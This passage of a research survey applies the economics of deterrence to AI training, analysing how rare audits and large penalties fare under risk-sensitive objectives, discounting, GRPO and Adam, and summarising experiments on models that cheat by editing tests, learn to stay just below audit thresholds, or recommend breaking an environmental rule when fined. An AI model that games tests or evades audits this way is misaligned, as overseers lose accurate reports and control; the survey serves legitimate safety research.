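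Liu and colleagues compared models trained with different values of α. Most of their results come from a very small model with 70 million parameters. On a test of harmful responses, where a higher score means less harm, the worst fifth of responses scored 8.48 on average after training with α = 0.1 and 5.57 after training with α = 0.9. The worst four fifths scored 9.14 and 8.74, so the extra caution did not lower this broader average. When the task was to write positive film reviews, training with α = 0.1 raised the score of the worst fifth from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered that of the worst four fifths from 0.89 to 0.79, though these scores varied a lot between training runs.

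They also trained one model that takes α as a setting, and it did about as well as separate models for each value. Writing the desired α into the prompt of a model without this training worked poorly and changed its attitude to risk much less. The worst fifth of its responses scored 0.98 on the harm test, compared with 8.54 for the trained model.

In these experiments, the risk comes from variation in a model's responses to the same prompt. The reward model scores every response in training, so chance doesn't determine which responses are checked. CVaR accounts for a penalty based on random checks only if the designer includes the result of the check in the return before selecting the worst episodes.

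Other researchers make language models risk seeking. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses exponential utility with a positive λ so that models explore more varied solutions. As λ rises, the objective moves from the average reward towards the highest one. This may help with mathematics, where one correct solution is worth many failed attempts, but it weakens the deterrent effect of rare penalties. With b = 1 and λ = 1, no penalty would deter test deletion unless the reviewer checked more than 63 per cent of episodes. A designer who combined this method with occasional audits could make the audits ineffective without noticing.

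*CurveRL* (2026) argues that no utility is best for every purpose, and that the choice reflects the designer's attitude to risk. An enforcer who wants to check less often has a clear reason to prefer a risk-averse objective, while someone training a model to find difficult proofs may prefer a risk-seeking one. If one training run must serve both purposes, the penalty may need a separate objective.

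### Objectives that copy prospect theory

A designer can also write cumulative prospect theory into the objective. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) developed early algorithms for this in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*. They identified two complications: the algorithm has to estimate the entire distribution of returns, and the best policy may have to choose between actions at random.

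Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a variant of REINFORCE that replaces each episode's return with a number that reflects the reference point, loss aversion and probability weights. In one test, systems chose between a certain gain of 2 and an even chance of 5 or nothing. In another, the same amounts were losses. The standard system took the option with the better average each time, so it gambled for the gain and accepted the certain loss. A system with risk-averse exponential utility avoided both gambles. Only the prospect-theory system took the certain gain and gambled to avoid the certain loss, as people often do.

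With the parameters used earlier for people, such an objective would have the same break-even penalties as a person, so a penalty of 13b would deter at p = 0.0001. In practice, the algorithm may need a different weighting function, because Lepel and Barakat's guarantees exclude functions like Prelec's, which becomes infinitely steep near zero. Lepel and Barakat suggest a version that leaves out the two ends of the curve. If that version leaves out the outermost 0.001 at each end, the weight on a probability of 0.0001 falls from 0.048 to about 0.0015, and the break-even penalty rises from 13b to about 650b. This removes most of the overweighting at the low probabilities where Becker's enforcer would benefit from it.

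In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue that ordinary language-model training already contains a distortion of this kind. Common training algorithms use clipping, which limits the effect of large changes in the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). *Humanline* proves that clipping is a special case of a procedure that imitates prospect theory's weights. But these weights apply to the probabilities of the model's own outputs, as a person might perceive them, not to the chance of a check. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a model trained with clipping to overweight a rare penalty.

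### Discount factors and the end of an episode

Many training objectives multiply a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 500 steps after the violation keeps about 0.7 per cent of its weight, and the break-even penalty is 152b/p. With γ = 0.999, it is only 1.65b/p. The multiplier on b/p is the same at every p, so the designer can still check less often and punish more severely. The same is true when a person pays a fine some time after the offence.

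Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, explain that a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 is equivalent to no discounting with a 1 per cent chance at every step that the episode ends. An agent trained with this discount factor therefore weights a penalty 500 steps away as if it had a 0.7 per cent chance of occurring. Designers often choose γ to keep training stable, and may not intend this effect on penalties. The RLHF objective that Liu and colleagues describe has no discount factor and scores the response as a whole, so it doesn't have this problem.

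Discounting limits the severity of a penalty that takes away a little at every step, just as it limits the severity of a long prison sentence. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, losing one point per step forever counts only as much as losing 100 points at once, so a designer who wants severe penalties should use a single large deduction.

A penalty that arrives after an episode ends has no weight in training. If an episode lasts an hour and the review takes a week, the return used in training contains no penalty, and raising F has no effect. If 40 per cent of reviews arrive too late, the effective probability of a penalty falls by 40 per cent, and F has to rise by two thirds to compensate.

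If reviews arrive after an episode ends, the designer can wait for them before updating the policy, or subtract each penalty from the stored return of the episode in which the violation occurred. If the penalty is also subtracted at the step where the violation took place, discounting doesn't reduce it for the delay. Courts can't backdate a fine in this way. Subtracting the penalty from whichever episode is running when the review arrives would discourage behaviour unrelated to the violation.

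### When a system has present bias

An ordinary discount factor is a form of steady discounting, so it makes a system impatient without giving it present bias. A system that plans to obey at a later step still obeys when it reaches that step.

Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), can reverse an agent's plans as the outcomes get closer. With k = 1, an agent would plan to forgo a gain of 1 that is nine steps away if an expected penalty of 1.5 followed one step after it. Once the gain was available immediately, the agent would take it, because the penalty would then be discounted to 0.75.

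Fedus and colleagues built a system that acts on hyperbolically discounted values. It learns the value of each action under many ordinary discount factors at once and combines them, since averaging ordinary discount curves over all values of γ between 0 and 1 produces a hyperbolic curve. They used hyperbolic discounting because it can be the right approach when the chance that an episode ends is unknown and varies between episodes. The system beat a strong standard one in 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learned the same values and acted on an ordinary discount factor did about as well, so the improvement came from learning over several horizons, and the hyperbolic choices made no significant difference.

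Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, object that this system applies the same rule at every step, although the best plan under hyperbolic discounting depends on how much time has passed. Their own method judges every decision by its value at the start of the episode. With k = 1, a penalty one step after a violation has half the weight of the gain if the violation occurs at the first step, and 10/11 of the weight if it occurs at the tenth. The break-even penalty therefore falls from 2b/p to 1.1b/p. Such a system is harder to deter early in an episode, but it doesn't abandon its plans. Hyperbolic discounting therefore leads to present bias only if the system also measures delays afresh from each decision, and a designer has to choose both features.

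Discounting also weakens risk aversion. Moghimi and colleagues prove that a system with a smooth utility function becomes nearly risk neutral about the distant future, because discounting shrinks the amounts at stake until the function's curvature hardly matters. For the risk-averse exponential utility in the table, with γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and a penalty that immediately follows the violation, the break-even penalty is 24b at the start of an episode and 97b after 500 steps, close to the 100b under the standard objective. A designer who checks less often because the system is risk averse would then deter violations early in a long task but not late in it.

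## What happens in training when the penalty is rarely sampled?

A system in training may not learn to avoid a violation if its sampled episodes contain too few penalties, even though the standard objective gives every penalty its full weight. More episodes fix this, because the updates are correct on average. But they may not help if the training algorithm shrinks large penalties, or if the system forgets the penalties it has already received. In two experiments that held the expected penalty constant, training language models worked better with frequent, mild penalties than with rare, severe ones.

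### How many violations does it take?

Suppose the system that earns b by deleting a failing test does so in 512 episodes of a training batch, and a reviewer checks one episode in 1,000. The chance that the reviewer catches none of the deletions is 0.999^512, or 60 per cent. When that happens, every deletion earns b and none is penalised, so the update makes deletion more likely.

The other 40 per cent of batches offset this. Suppose the penalty is 1,500b, so the expected penalty is 1.5b and each deletion loses the system 0.5b on average. In a batch without a penalty, the 512 deletions gain a total of 512b. A batch with at least one penalty has 1.28 of them on average, so its average total is a loss of about 1,400b. The average over all batches is a loss of 256b, or 0.5b per deletion, which matches the objective.

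Most updates therefore point the wrong way, although their average does not. Someone who neglects small probabilities, or who recalls only a few past violations, may ignore a larger penalty no matter how often they commit the violation. But training adds up the updates from all batches, so one large penalty can outweigh many batches without any.

A rarely sampled penalty makes the training signal noisy. If the expected penalty pF equals b, the variance of the penalty for a single violation is b²(1 − p)/p. Averaging over n violations divides the variance by n, so the standard error falls to a tenth of b when n is 100(1 − p)/p.

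| Probability of detection p | Break-even penalty | Chance that 512 violations bring no penalty | Violations needed to estimate the expected penalty to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10b | almost 0 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 100b | 0.6% | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 1,000b | 60% | 99,900 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000b | 95% | 999,900 |

In every row, the reviewer catches about 100 of the violations in the last column. If the system has to learn the expected penalty this precisely, cutting p from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore spreads the same number of checks over ten times as many episodes. That may suit a designer whose episodes are cheap and whose reviewers are expensive, but it removes much of the saving that Becker's enforcer makes when people already know the odds.

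Training needs less precision when the penalty is harsher, because the system only has to learn that violating loses reward on average. But it must still receive the penalty at least once, and it needs about 3/p violations to have a 95 per cent chance of doing so. At p = 0.001 that is 3,000 violations, regardless of the size of F.

Violations also become scarcer as training succeeds. If the system deletes tests in only 5 per cent of episodes, it takes about two million episodes to produce 100,000 deletions. If training takes place in the real world, each deletion may do harm.

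### Penalty size when detection is reliable

When the reviewer catches nearly every violation, the size of the penalty has roughly the effect that the break-even formula predicts. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to solve programming problems. A solution earned 1 point if it passed the visible tests, and the model could cheat by editing those tests. A monitor that read the model's internal states detected cheating very accurately, and training subtracted the monitor's score, between 0 and 1, times a penalty weight from the reward.

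Without a penalty, 82 per cent of passing solutions involved cheating. The share was 81 per cent with a penalty weight of 0.5, 30 per cent with a weight of 1, and 3 per cent with a weight of 10. These results fit a break-even weight of 1, because at any smaller weight a detected cheat still earns more than an honest failure. At a weight of 1, longer training eliminated cheating.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller penalties worked. In its arithmetic puzzles, a model has to reach a target number but can cheat by rewriting the test or changing the target. One model had previously learned from examples, 1.2 per cent of which involved cheating. After further training without a penalty, it cheated on up to 96 per cent of puzzles. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all kept cheating below 20 per cent, and larger ones suppressed it more. Raising the penalty also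 reduced cheating on other coding tasks. The share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38 to 15 per cent on one benchmark and from 14 to 3 per cent on another.

In *Countdown-Code*, a detected cheat still earned at least 0.25, while an honest failure earned nothing. The penalties probably worked because the model could often solve the puzzle, and an honest solution earned the full point. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, honest solutions passed the tests in less than a third of attempts, even with strong penalties. The gain from a violation, b, therefore depends on what else the system can do, and a penalty that deters violations on easy tasks may fail on hard ones.

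### Trading penalty size for checks

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, varied the rate of checks and the size of the penalty. They trained small language models with a reward model that overrates some answers, such as those with confident but invented details. A check replaced this reward with a more reliable score and subtracted a penalty proportional to how far the reward model had overrated the answer beyond a set tolerance. The check rate multiplied by the penalty multiplier was always 1, with rates of 2, 5 and 20 per cent paired with multipliers of 50, 20 and 5 respectively.

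Frequent mild audits worked best, although Becker's model predicts equal deterrence in all three conditions. Raising the audit rate from 2 to 20 per cent increased the trained model's win rate, as judged by other language models, by about four percentage points. Rare severe audits were barely better than no audits. Teodorescu and colleagues found the same ordering in people who learned from experience.

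Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. Each of their updates used 512 answers, and at the start about one answer in ten exceeded the tolerance. An average batch therefore contained about one fine at the 2 per cent rate and ten at the 20 per cent rate. But a check also corrected the reward, so more checks would have given the model better information even without fines. The comparison therefore doesn't purely test certainty against severity.

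*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison. The researchers used the *Countdown-Code* puzzle to train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. A successful cheat scored 1 point more than an honest failure. When the researchers checked every accepted answer, each cheat lost 2 points. When they checked a random 28 per cent, each cheat they caught lost 7.14 points, so the expected penalty was again 2.

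Both policies reduced cheating, but the rare, larger penalty left the model less accurate on new puzzles, which a designer who measured only cheating would have missed. Its accuracy was 6 to 12 percentage points below that of the researchers' own method, which is more careful in choosing which answers to check. Checking every answer came within about two points of that method. Li and colleagues conclude that training depends on both the average update and the randomness of updates.

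When the researchers tested smaller penalties on a set of programming problems, the model gained 3 points for cheating and lost 6 if caught. They checked a random third of accepted answers, so the expected penalty was about 2 points, less than the gain. Late in training, around half of all responses still cheated. Becker's formula predicts cheating when the expected penalty is smaller than the gain, so this result is not evidence against large penalties.

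Moderately rare checks can work. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment with a language model that could copy a misleading hint to earn reward. Auditing accepted answers reduced cheating and increased correct answers at audit probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. None of these experiments used a rate below 2 per cent, so they provide little evidence about penalties as rare as one in 1,000.

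### Algorithms that shrink large penalties

Reward clipping is the simplest way for a severe penalty to lose its extra severity. It limits each reward to a fixed range, so a penalty beyond that range has no more effect than one at its edge.

GRPO can have a similar effect. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and, in its usual form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Li and colleagues prove that, without the division, the average update depends on random checks only through the probability of a check multiplied by the change in reward, so Becker's trade holds exactly on average. With the division, a very large penalty also raises the standard deviation, which limits the penalty's effect.

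Suppose one of 16 responses cheats and the other 15 fail honestly. If nobody checks the cheat, its normalized reward is +3.75. If a reviewer catches it, its normalized reward is −3.75, whether the penalty is slightly larger than the gain or a million times larger. The average update therefore discourages cheating only if reviewers catch more than half of such cheats.

In a group of four cheats and 12 failures, each cheat scores +1.68 if the reviewer catches none of them, for a total of +6.7. If the reviewer catches one and the penalty is huge, that cheat scores −3.75 and the other three score +0.25 each, for a total of only −3. Averaged over all cases, including those where the reviewer catches several cheats, the update discourages cheating only if p is above about 0.23. Below that rate, no penalty works for a group like this, much as no affordable fine deters a risk-seeking person when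 checks are too rare. Running more episodes doesn't remove this limit, because the average update itself is wrong. Designers can avoid it by leaving out the division, but the updates then vary more.

The optimizer, which turns each update's gradient into a change in the system's parameters, can also shrink the effect of rare penalties. The widely used optimizer Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of recent squared gradients. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) shows that this can move the parameters in the wrong direction.

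In their example, the system adjusts a single number x between −1 and 1 to minimize a loss. With probability 0.01 the loss is 1010x, which calls for a lower x, and otherwise it is −10x, which calls for a higher one. If x measures how much the system violates a rule, this is the same as a gain of 10 and a penalty of 1,020 with a 1 per cent chance. The average gradient is

0.01 · 1010 − 0.99 · 10 = 0.2,

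so the best choice is x = −1. Adam nevertheless moves x to 1, the worst possible value.

When the large gradient arrives, it raises the running average, which shrinks its own step. The average then declines, and the steps in the other direction grow until the next large gradient. A simplified calculation shows how this changes Becker's trade. Suppose penalties come at regular intervals, the running average loses 1 per cent of its value at each step, and Adam's momentum is switched off.

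| One penalty every | Break-even penalty with ordinary gradient steps | Break-even penalty with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 100b | about 130b |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000b | about 30,000b |

A tenfold cut in checks then requires a penalty more than 200 times as large. With the more usual setting, in which the running average loses 0.1 per cent per step, a penalty applied once every 1,000 steps breaks even at about 1,300b. The problem therefore becomes serious when the gap between penalties is much longer than the period the running average covers. Reddi and colleagues prove that, for any fixed setting in the usual range, Adam fails on some optimisation problem.

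Longer training doesn't help here, but larger batches do, because Adam rescales the gradients only after they are averaged across the batch. With 512 violations per batch and p = 0.001, two in five batches contain a penalty, so the gaps in the example wouldn't arise. Such gaps become more likely when violations are rare.

Ordinary gradient descent, which doesn't rescale its steps, moves x the right way. So does AMSGrad, Reddi and colleagues' version of Adam, which divides by the largest value the running average has reached. But one huge penalty can keep its later steps small. *Expectigrad* (2020) repeats the experiment and finds that AMSGrad needs nearly ten times as much experience to reach the right answer as an optimizer that averages over all of training.

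### Forgetting a penalty

A system can also learn to avoid a penalty and later return to the behaviour that caused it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) studied this in deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate the value of each action from a store of recent experience. In one game, a player earns more reward for standing higher on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. A DQN quickly learned to stay away from the edge. Later in training, it began to walk to the right regardless of its position, and fell again.

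Large negative rewards did not solve the problem. Once the system avoids falling, new experience gradually replaces the stored episodes that contain falls. Further updates then change the network without any examples of what happens at the edge, so its estimates there can drift until they favor falling.

In this game, every fall had its full consequence, and falls were rare only because the system had learned to avoid them. Infrequent checks would probably make forgetting worse. Suppose a store holds 10,000 episodes, of which 1 per cent contain a violation, and a reviewer checks one episode in 100. The store will contain one penalty on average, with a 37 per cent chance of containing none. If the system starts violating again, the reviewer will catch it only after 100 more violations on average.

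Showing the network stored catastrophes more often did not help, but adding a second network to predict whether a catastrophe was near did. A prediction of catastrophe lowered the first network's estimate of an action's value. Half of the second network's training examples came from a permanent store of dangerous situations. Within 14 attempts, every system with this addition had stopped falling. The method needs someone to recognize a catastrophe after it happens, so with rare checks, the permanent store would contain only violations that a reviewer had caught.

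GRPO doesn't normally store old episodes, so it can't lose penalties in this way. The effect of past penalties remains only in the model's parameters, which later updates can change.

### Avoiding too much

Rare penalties can also make a learning system too cautious. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, examine ε-greedy, a simple algorithm that usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far but chooses at random with probability ε. The algorithm comes to prefer a safe action to a risky one with the same true average reward, even though nothing in its rule refers to risk.

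The cause is the same as in the hot stove effect in people. A bad result lowers the risky action's recorded average, so the algorithm takes that action less often and collects little evidence that could correct that average.

Haupt and Narayanan prove that the probability of choosing the safe action approaches 1 under these conditions:

- The safe action always gives the same reward, and no other action has a higher average.
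- Rewards from the other actions are continuous and symmetric around their averages. The proof also covers an even chance of gaining or losing 1.
- ε falls to zero, but slowly enough that the algorithm goes on trying every action indefinitely.

In the simulations, the algorithm also favoured the safer action when rewards were asymmetric. It still favoured the safer action, though not exclusively, when that action was somewhat random too. It could also favour the safer action for a long time when the risky one was better on average.

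The theorem doesn't directly cover rare penalties, because their payoffs are far from symmetric, but a similar process can occur. Suppose violating gains b, obeying gains nothing, and each violation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a penalty of 1,000b, so the two options have equal average payoffs. An ε-greedy system that has tried violating keeps doing so until its first penalty. If this comes on the 200th violation, the recorded average payoff from violating falls to −4b and the system switches to obeying. It then violates only when it chooses at random, which happens about once every 200 steps if ε = 0.01. The average returns to zero only after 800 more violations without a penalty, which would take about 160,000 steps, and there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one of those violations is penalised.

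The system is therefore too bold at first and too cautious later. An enforcer may welcome the caution, but the reviewer's mistakes become more harmful. If the reviewer wrongly penalizes a legitimate change to a test, a large penalty could deter the system from making legitimate changes for just as long.

Haupt and Narayanan offer two corrections. The first divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the algorithm chose that action, so results from rarely chosen actions count for more. They prove that this restores risk neutrality for two actions with equal average rewards, one of which has a certain reward, if ε falls slowly enough. Dividing by the full probability makes the algorithm risk seeking, which would be worse than the original problem for a designer who relies on rare penalties. The second correction adds a bonus to actions that the algorithm has rarely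 tried, and works with more than two actions.

### How many penalties are enough?

No study has measured how many penalties a language model needs before it stops committing a violation, but one has counted how many successes it needs to learn a rare action. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. After the key had failed several times, trying another tool was the better choice, but some models had rarely seen this in their training data.

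The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation. The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched tools and won predicted whether a run learned to switch. With 10 such groups expected, about one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did. Most of the 210 runs learned to switch either for none of the nine kinds of obstacle (138 runs) or for all nine (53 runs), and only 19 fell in between.

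A run could fail to learn a rare action simply because training was too short. When the training data showed the switch in 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of the runs with the normal amount of training learned it. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as expected from the count. Some changes to training, such as a lower learning rate, doubled or tripled the threshold of 35.

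If the same threshold applied to penalties, a designer could calculate how much training a rare check requires. Suppose every response violates, each violation draws a penalty with probability p = 0.001, and groups contain eight responses. About 0.8 per cent of groups then contain a penalty, so it takes about 4,400 groups, or 35,000 responses, to get 35 groups with one. At p = 0.0001, it takes about 350,000 responses.

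Applying the result to penalties is an inference, for several reasons. In the puzzles, a group in which every attempt failed had no effect on the model. But a group without a penalty makes any violation in it more likely, because the violation earns more than an honest failure. This suggests that penalties may need to be sampled more times than successes were. But a penalty can be far larger than the single point for solving a puzzle, so fewer might be enough. Penalties also have to make a common action rarer, whereas the successes made a rare action more common. Finally, the largest model had 85 million parameters, a small fraction of the number in models that companies deploy.

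The puzzles may be more informative about the honest alternative. If a model almost never fixes the code behind a failing test, penalizing deletion can stop it from deleting tests without teaching it to fix the code, because training can reward honest fixes only when the model produces them.

### Looking where violations are likely

Designers can see more penalties without running more episodes if they choose episodes in which a failure is likely. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues did this when testing trained systems in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). One of their systems controlled a simulated human body and fell over about once in 110,000 episodes. They would have needed more than 300,000 random test episodes, more than the system was trained on, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall.

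To find falls faster, they trained a second network to predict which starting positions led to failure. They trained it on data from earlier versions of the system, which fell more often and in related ways. Finding a failure by testing the positions it rated most dangerous took about 3,100 times fewer episodes for the simulated body and 198 times fewer for a simulated car.

Such a sample exaggerates how often the system fails. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving oversampled episodes less weight, as Greenberg and colleagues did in the maze with a guard. The estimate is then right on average, as long as every position that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected. They needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the body's failure rate to within a factor of three.

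The same method could apply to penalties in training, where the designer can choose whether to make the correction. Suppose a detector that is easy to run flags 2 per cent of episodes, and these contain 80 per cent of all violations. Checking the flagged episodes takes no more work than checking a random 2 per cent, but it raises the average chance of catching a violation from 0.02 to 0.8. If the designer cuts the penalty 40-fold to compensate, the average expected penalty stays the same and the noise falls. If the designer leaves the penalty unchanged, violations count 40 times as much on average, so the designer can deliberately overweight them by a chosen amount.

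The averages combine violations that are penalized differently. The detector misses a fifth of violations, and these carry no penalty unless the designer also checks some unflagged episodes at random. Without those checks, a system could learn to commit only the violations that the detector misses.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fits a standard curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the worst returns and uses it to estimate losses more extreme than any in the sample. This reduces noise when bad outcomes range smoothly from mild to severe, and can make a system that focuses on its worst outcomes give more weight to rare disasters. The method is less suited to a fixed penalty that a reviewer imposes at random, because if the sample contains no penalty, ordinary bad returns don't indicate that a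 penalty of 1,000b exists.

Evidence on targeted checks in language-model training is mixed. Li and colleagues' method checks whole groups of responses, starting with those in which the fewest responses pass, because an uncaught cheat gains most when few others in its group pass. On programming problems, this brought cheating close to zero within about ten updates, while random checks with the same penalty and budget rule failed. Wang and colleagues, however, found random audits as effective per audit as targeted ones. Their targeted audits examined answers whose reward exceeded a second reward model's score by more than a fixed amount. After training, slightly more answers than expected fell just below that threshold, an early sign that the models had learned to avoid being audited rather than to stop committing violations.

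## How do language models respond to audit rates and penalties they are told about?

Language models generally obey a rule more often when they read that audits are likely and fines are large. But mentioning a small, unlikely fine can make them obey less often than not mentioning a fine, and changing the wording can affect their behavior more than changing the threat. The models in these experiments have finished training, and they make their choices after reading about a penalty in their instructions or seeing penalties earlier in the same conversation.

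### A purchasing assistant and an environmental rule

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* reports an experiment in which twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. An employee asked which of five suppliers should provide printer toner. The cheapest charged $2,800. The cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, took longer to deliver and had slightly worse reviews. The assistant's instructions included a reminder that budgets were tight and described a state environmental regulation in one of three ways: as requiring certified suppliers, only as being in force, or as being in force but not mandatory. The instructions also described one of four levels of enforcement, and the researchers ran each combination 25 times with each model.

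The table averages the share of certified purchases over the twelve models.

| Wording of the regulation | No penalty mentioned | Audit "unlikely but possible", $2,400 fine | Audit "possible", $4,800 fine | Audit "likely", $7,200 fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| In force | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Not mandatory | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

The smallest fine lowered compliance in the first two rows. If a fine only added to the cost of a violation, compliance should rise from left to right in every row. It does so only in the last row, where the models had permission to ignore the regulation and the fine was the main reason to follow it.

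Google's Gemini 3 Flash reacted most strongly when the regulation was a requirement. It complied in 100 per cent of trials with no fine mentioned, 34 per cent with the small fine, 86 per cent with the medium one and 100 per cent with the large one. Five of the twelve models complied in every trial at all four levels of enforcement. Three models account for about four fifths of the average fall in compliance.

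Becker's account also predicts that wording makes no difference, but the figures in the first column range from 98 to 15 per cent depending on the wording. This isn't an entirely fair test of the account, because describing a regulation as not mandatory changes the rule itself, and saying only that it is in force leaves the reader to guess what it requires.

The models never saw numerical odds, but the condition pF ≥ b shows that the experiment depends little on how they judged the odds. An uncertified supplier saves the company $2,400, so b is $2,400 if we ignore the faster delivery and better reviews. The small fine is also $2,400. Even if an audit were certain, breaking the rule would leave the company no worse off than obeying it, so an assistant that only minimized cost would break the rule whatever probability it assumed. The large fine deters such an assistant if the chance of an audit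 is at least one third, which almost any reading of "likely" satisfies. The model's interpretation of the wording matters much only for the medium fine, which deters at a chance of one half or more.

The design also can't separate the effect of certainty from the effect of severity, because the audit becomes more likely as the fine grows. Becker's enforcer would instead raise the fine and make audits less likely.

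### When a fine looks like a price

Misjudged odds do not explain the fall from 100 to 34 per cent, because someone who underestimates the chance of a fine still has at least as much reason to obey as before the fine existed. The researchers compare the result with a study of daycare centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000). Parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as the price of extra care.

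The models' explanations fit this account. In 96 per cent of 6,743 violations across the paper's experiments, the model mentioned the rule or its enforcement and still recommended an uncertified supplier. But stating an unlikely $2,400 fine may also have suggested that breaking the law had only minor consequences, whereas a model told only that the law requires something may infer that they are serious.

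Renaming the penalty gives the price account some support. With the regulation in force and the medium fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied in 64 per cent of trials when the instructions called the payment a "fine" and 28 per cent when they called it a "charge". However, compliance was 60 per cent with "surcharge", which sounds just as commercial as "charge", and only 48 per cent with "penalty". Each wording was tested in 25 trials, so the margin of error is nearly 20 points either way.

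In another condition, the company's board made cost the top priority and said to choose the savings if the expected fine was smaller than the extra cost of a certified supplier. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, the expected fine is well above the extra cost of $2,400, so an assistant that applied this test would have bought certified toner. Yet average compliance was 29 per cent, compared with 92 per cent without the policy, and Gemini 3 Flash never complied. Most of the models seem to have responded to the emphasis on cost without comparing the two amounts.

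Social disapproval, by contrast, led to high compliance without any mention of a penalty. When the instructions said that local groups had criticized companies for using uncertified suppliers, average compliance was 94 per cent, about as high as with a likely audit and a $7,200 fine.

### Hearing that others were or weren't caught

Some of the employee's messages changed the apparent chance of an audit. In one, the employee said that another office had just paid a $4,800 fine for a similar purchase. When the regulation was in force and the fine in the instructions was small, average compliance rose from 45 to 80 per cent with this message, and compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 8 to 92 per cent. The size of the other office's fine may account for part of the rise, since it was twice the fine in the instructions. News that the other office had escaped an audit had a smaller effect,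 which was statistically significant for only two models.

In another message, the employee had heard that audits in the area practically never happened. With the same small fine, compliance fell from 68 to 24 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and from 50 to 5 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B complied every time. This message comes closest to changing only the certainty of punishment, but a model could also take it as a hint that the employee wanted the cheaper toner.

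Deadlines had the strongest effect. When the fine was small and the employee said that a week was too long to wait for delivery, no model complied in more than 9 per cent of trials. This result is weak evidence of how models judge audits, because a deadline raises the gain from a violation, so even an assistant that weighed the odds perfectly would need a larger fine to deter it.

### Gambles with stated odds

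Questions about simple gambles leave out the company, the law and the employee. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put classic questions from psychology to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, 100 times each. In one question, which resembles Becker's trade at a low probability, the model chooses between losing $5 for certain and a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000. Paying the $5 corresponds to obeying, and $5,000 is the risk-neutral break-even penalty, b/p. Most people accept the certain loss, as overweighting predicts. When the same amounts are gains, most prefer the gamble.

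Bini and colleagues scored the two answers as a pair. None of the four advanced large models ever gave the human pair. GPT-4's answers were scored as rational in 92 per cent of trials and Llama 3 70B's in 28 per cent, while those of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never were. In a similar pair of questions, the rational answer was to take the safe option both times. If the same standard applied here, the human pair and the rational pair both include the certain $5 loss, so any pair that matched neither must have included the gamble instead. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would then always have risked losing $5,000 to avoid losing $5, and a penalty of b/p would not have deterred them.

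That may be less alarming than it sounds. The two options have the same average loss, so even a slight dislike of guaranteed losses could decide every answer. The question doesn't show whether a $6,000 penalty would have been enough to change these models' answers or whether they would have ignored a $5 million one.

Another question tested for present bias by offering $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and then $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave the answers typical of present bias, taking the $100 in the first case and waiting for the $110 in the second. Llama 3 70B did so in 93 per cent of trials, and GPT-4 never did.

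### Does prospect theory describe language models?

The evidence that prospect theory describes language models' choices is mixed. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each, and fitted the theory's parameters to their choices. The fit met the researchers' standard for five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not for the other two.

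A model can fit the theory even if its parameters are very different from people's. The next table puts the estimates into the deterrence condition used earlier for human offenders. The figures for people come from a 2010 study in Vietnam that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark.

| | Weight on a 10 per cent chance | Break-even penalty at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 10% | 10b |
| People | 17% | 3.2b |
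| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 17b |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.14% | about 66,000b |

Gemini 2.5 Flash overweights the small chance of a penalty, but its value function flattens so quickly that a large loss counts for little more than a moderate one. Deterring it therefore takes a larger penalty than deterring a risk-neutral person. The figure for GPT-5-Mini suggests that the model gave small chances very little weight, though the figure is hardly a realistic forecast.

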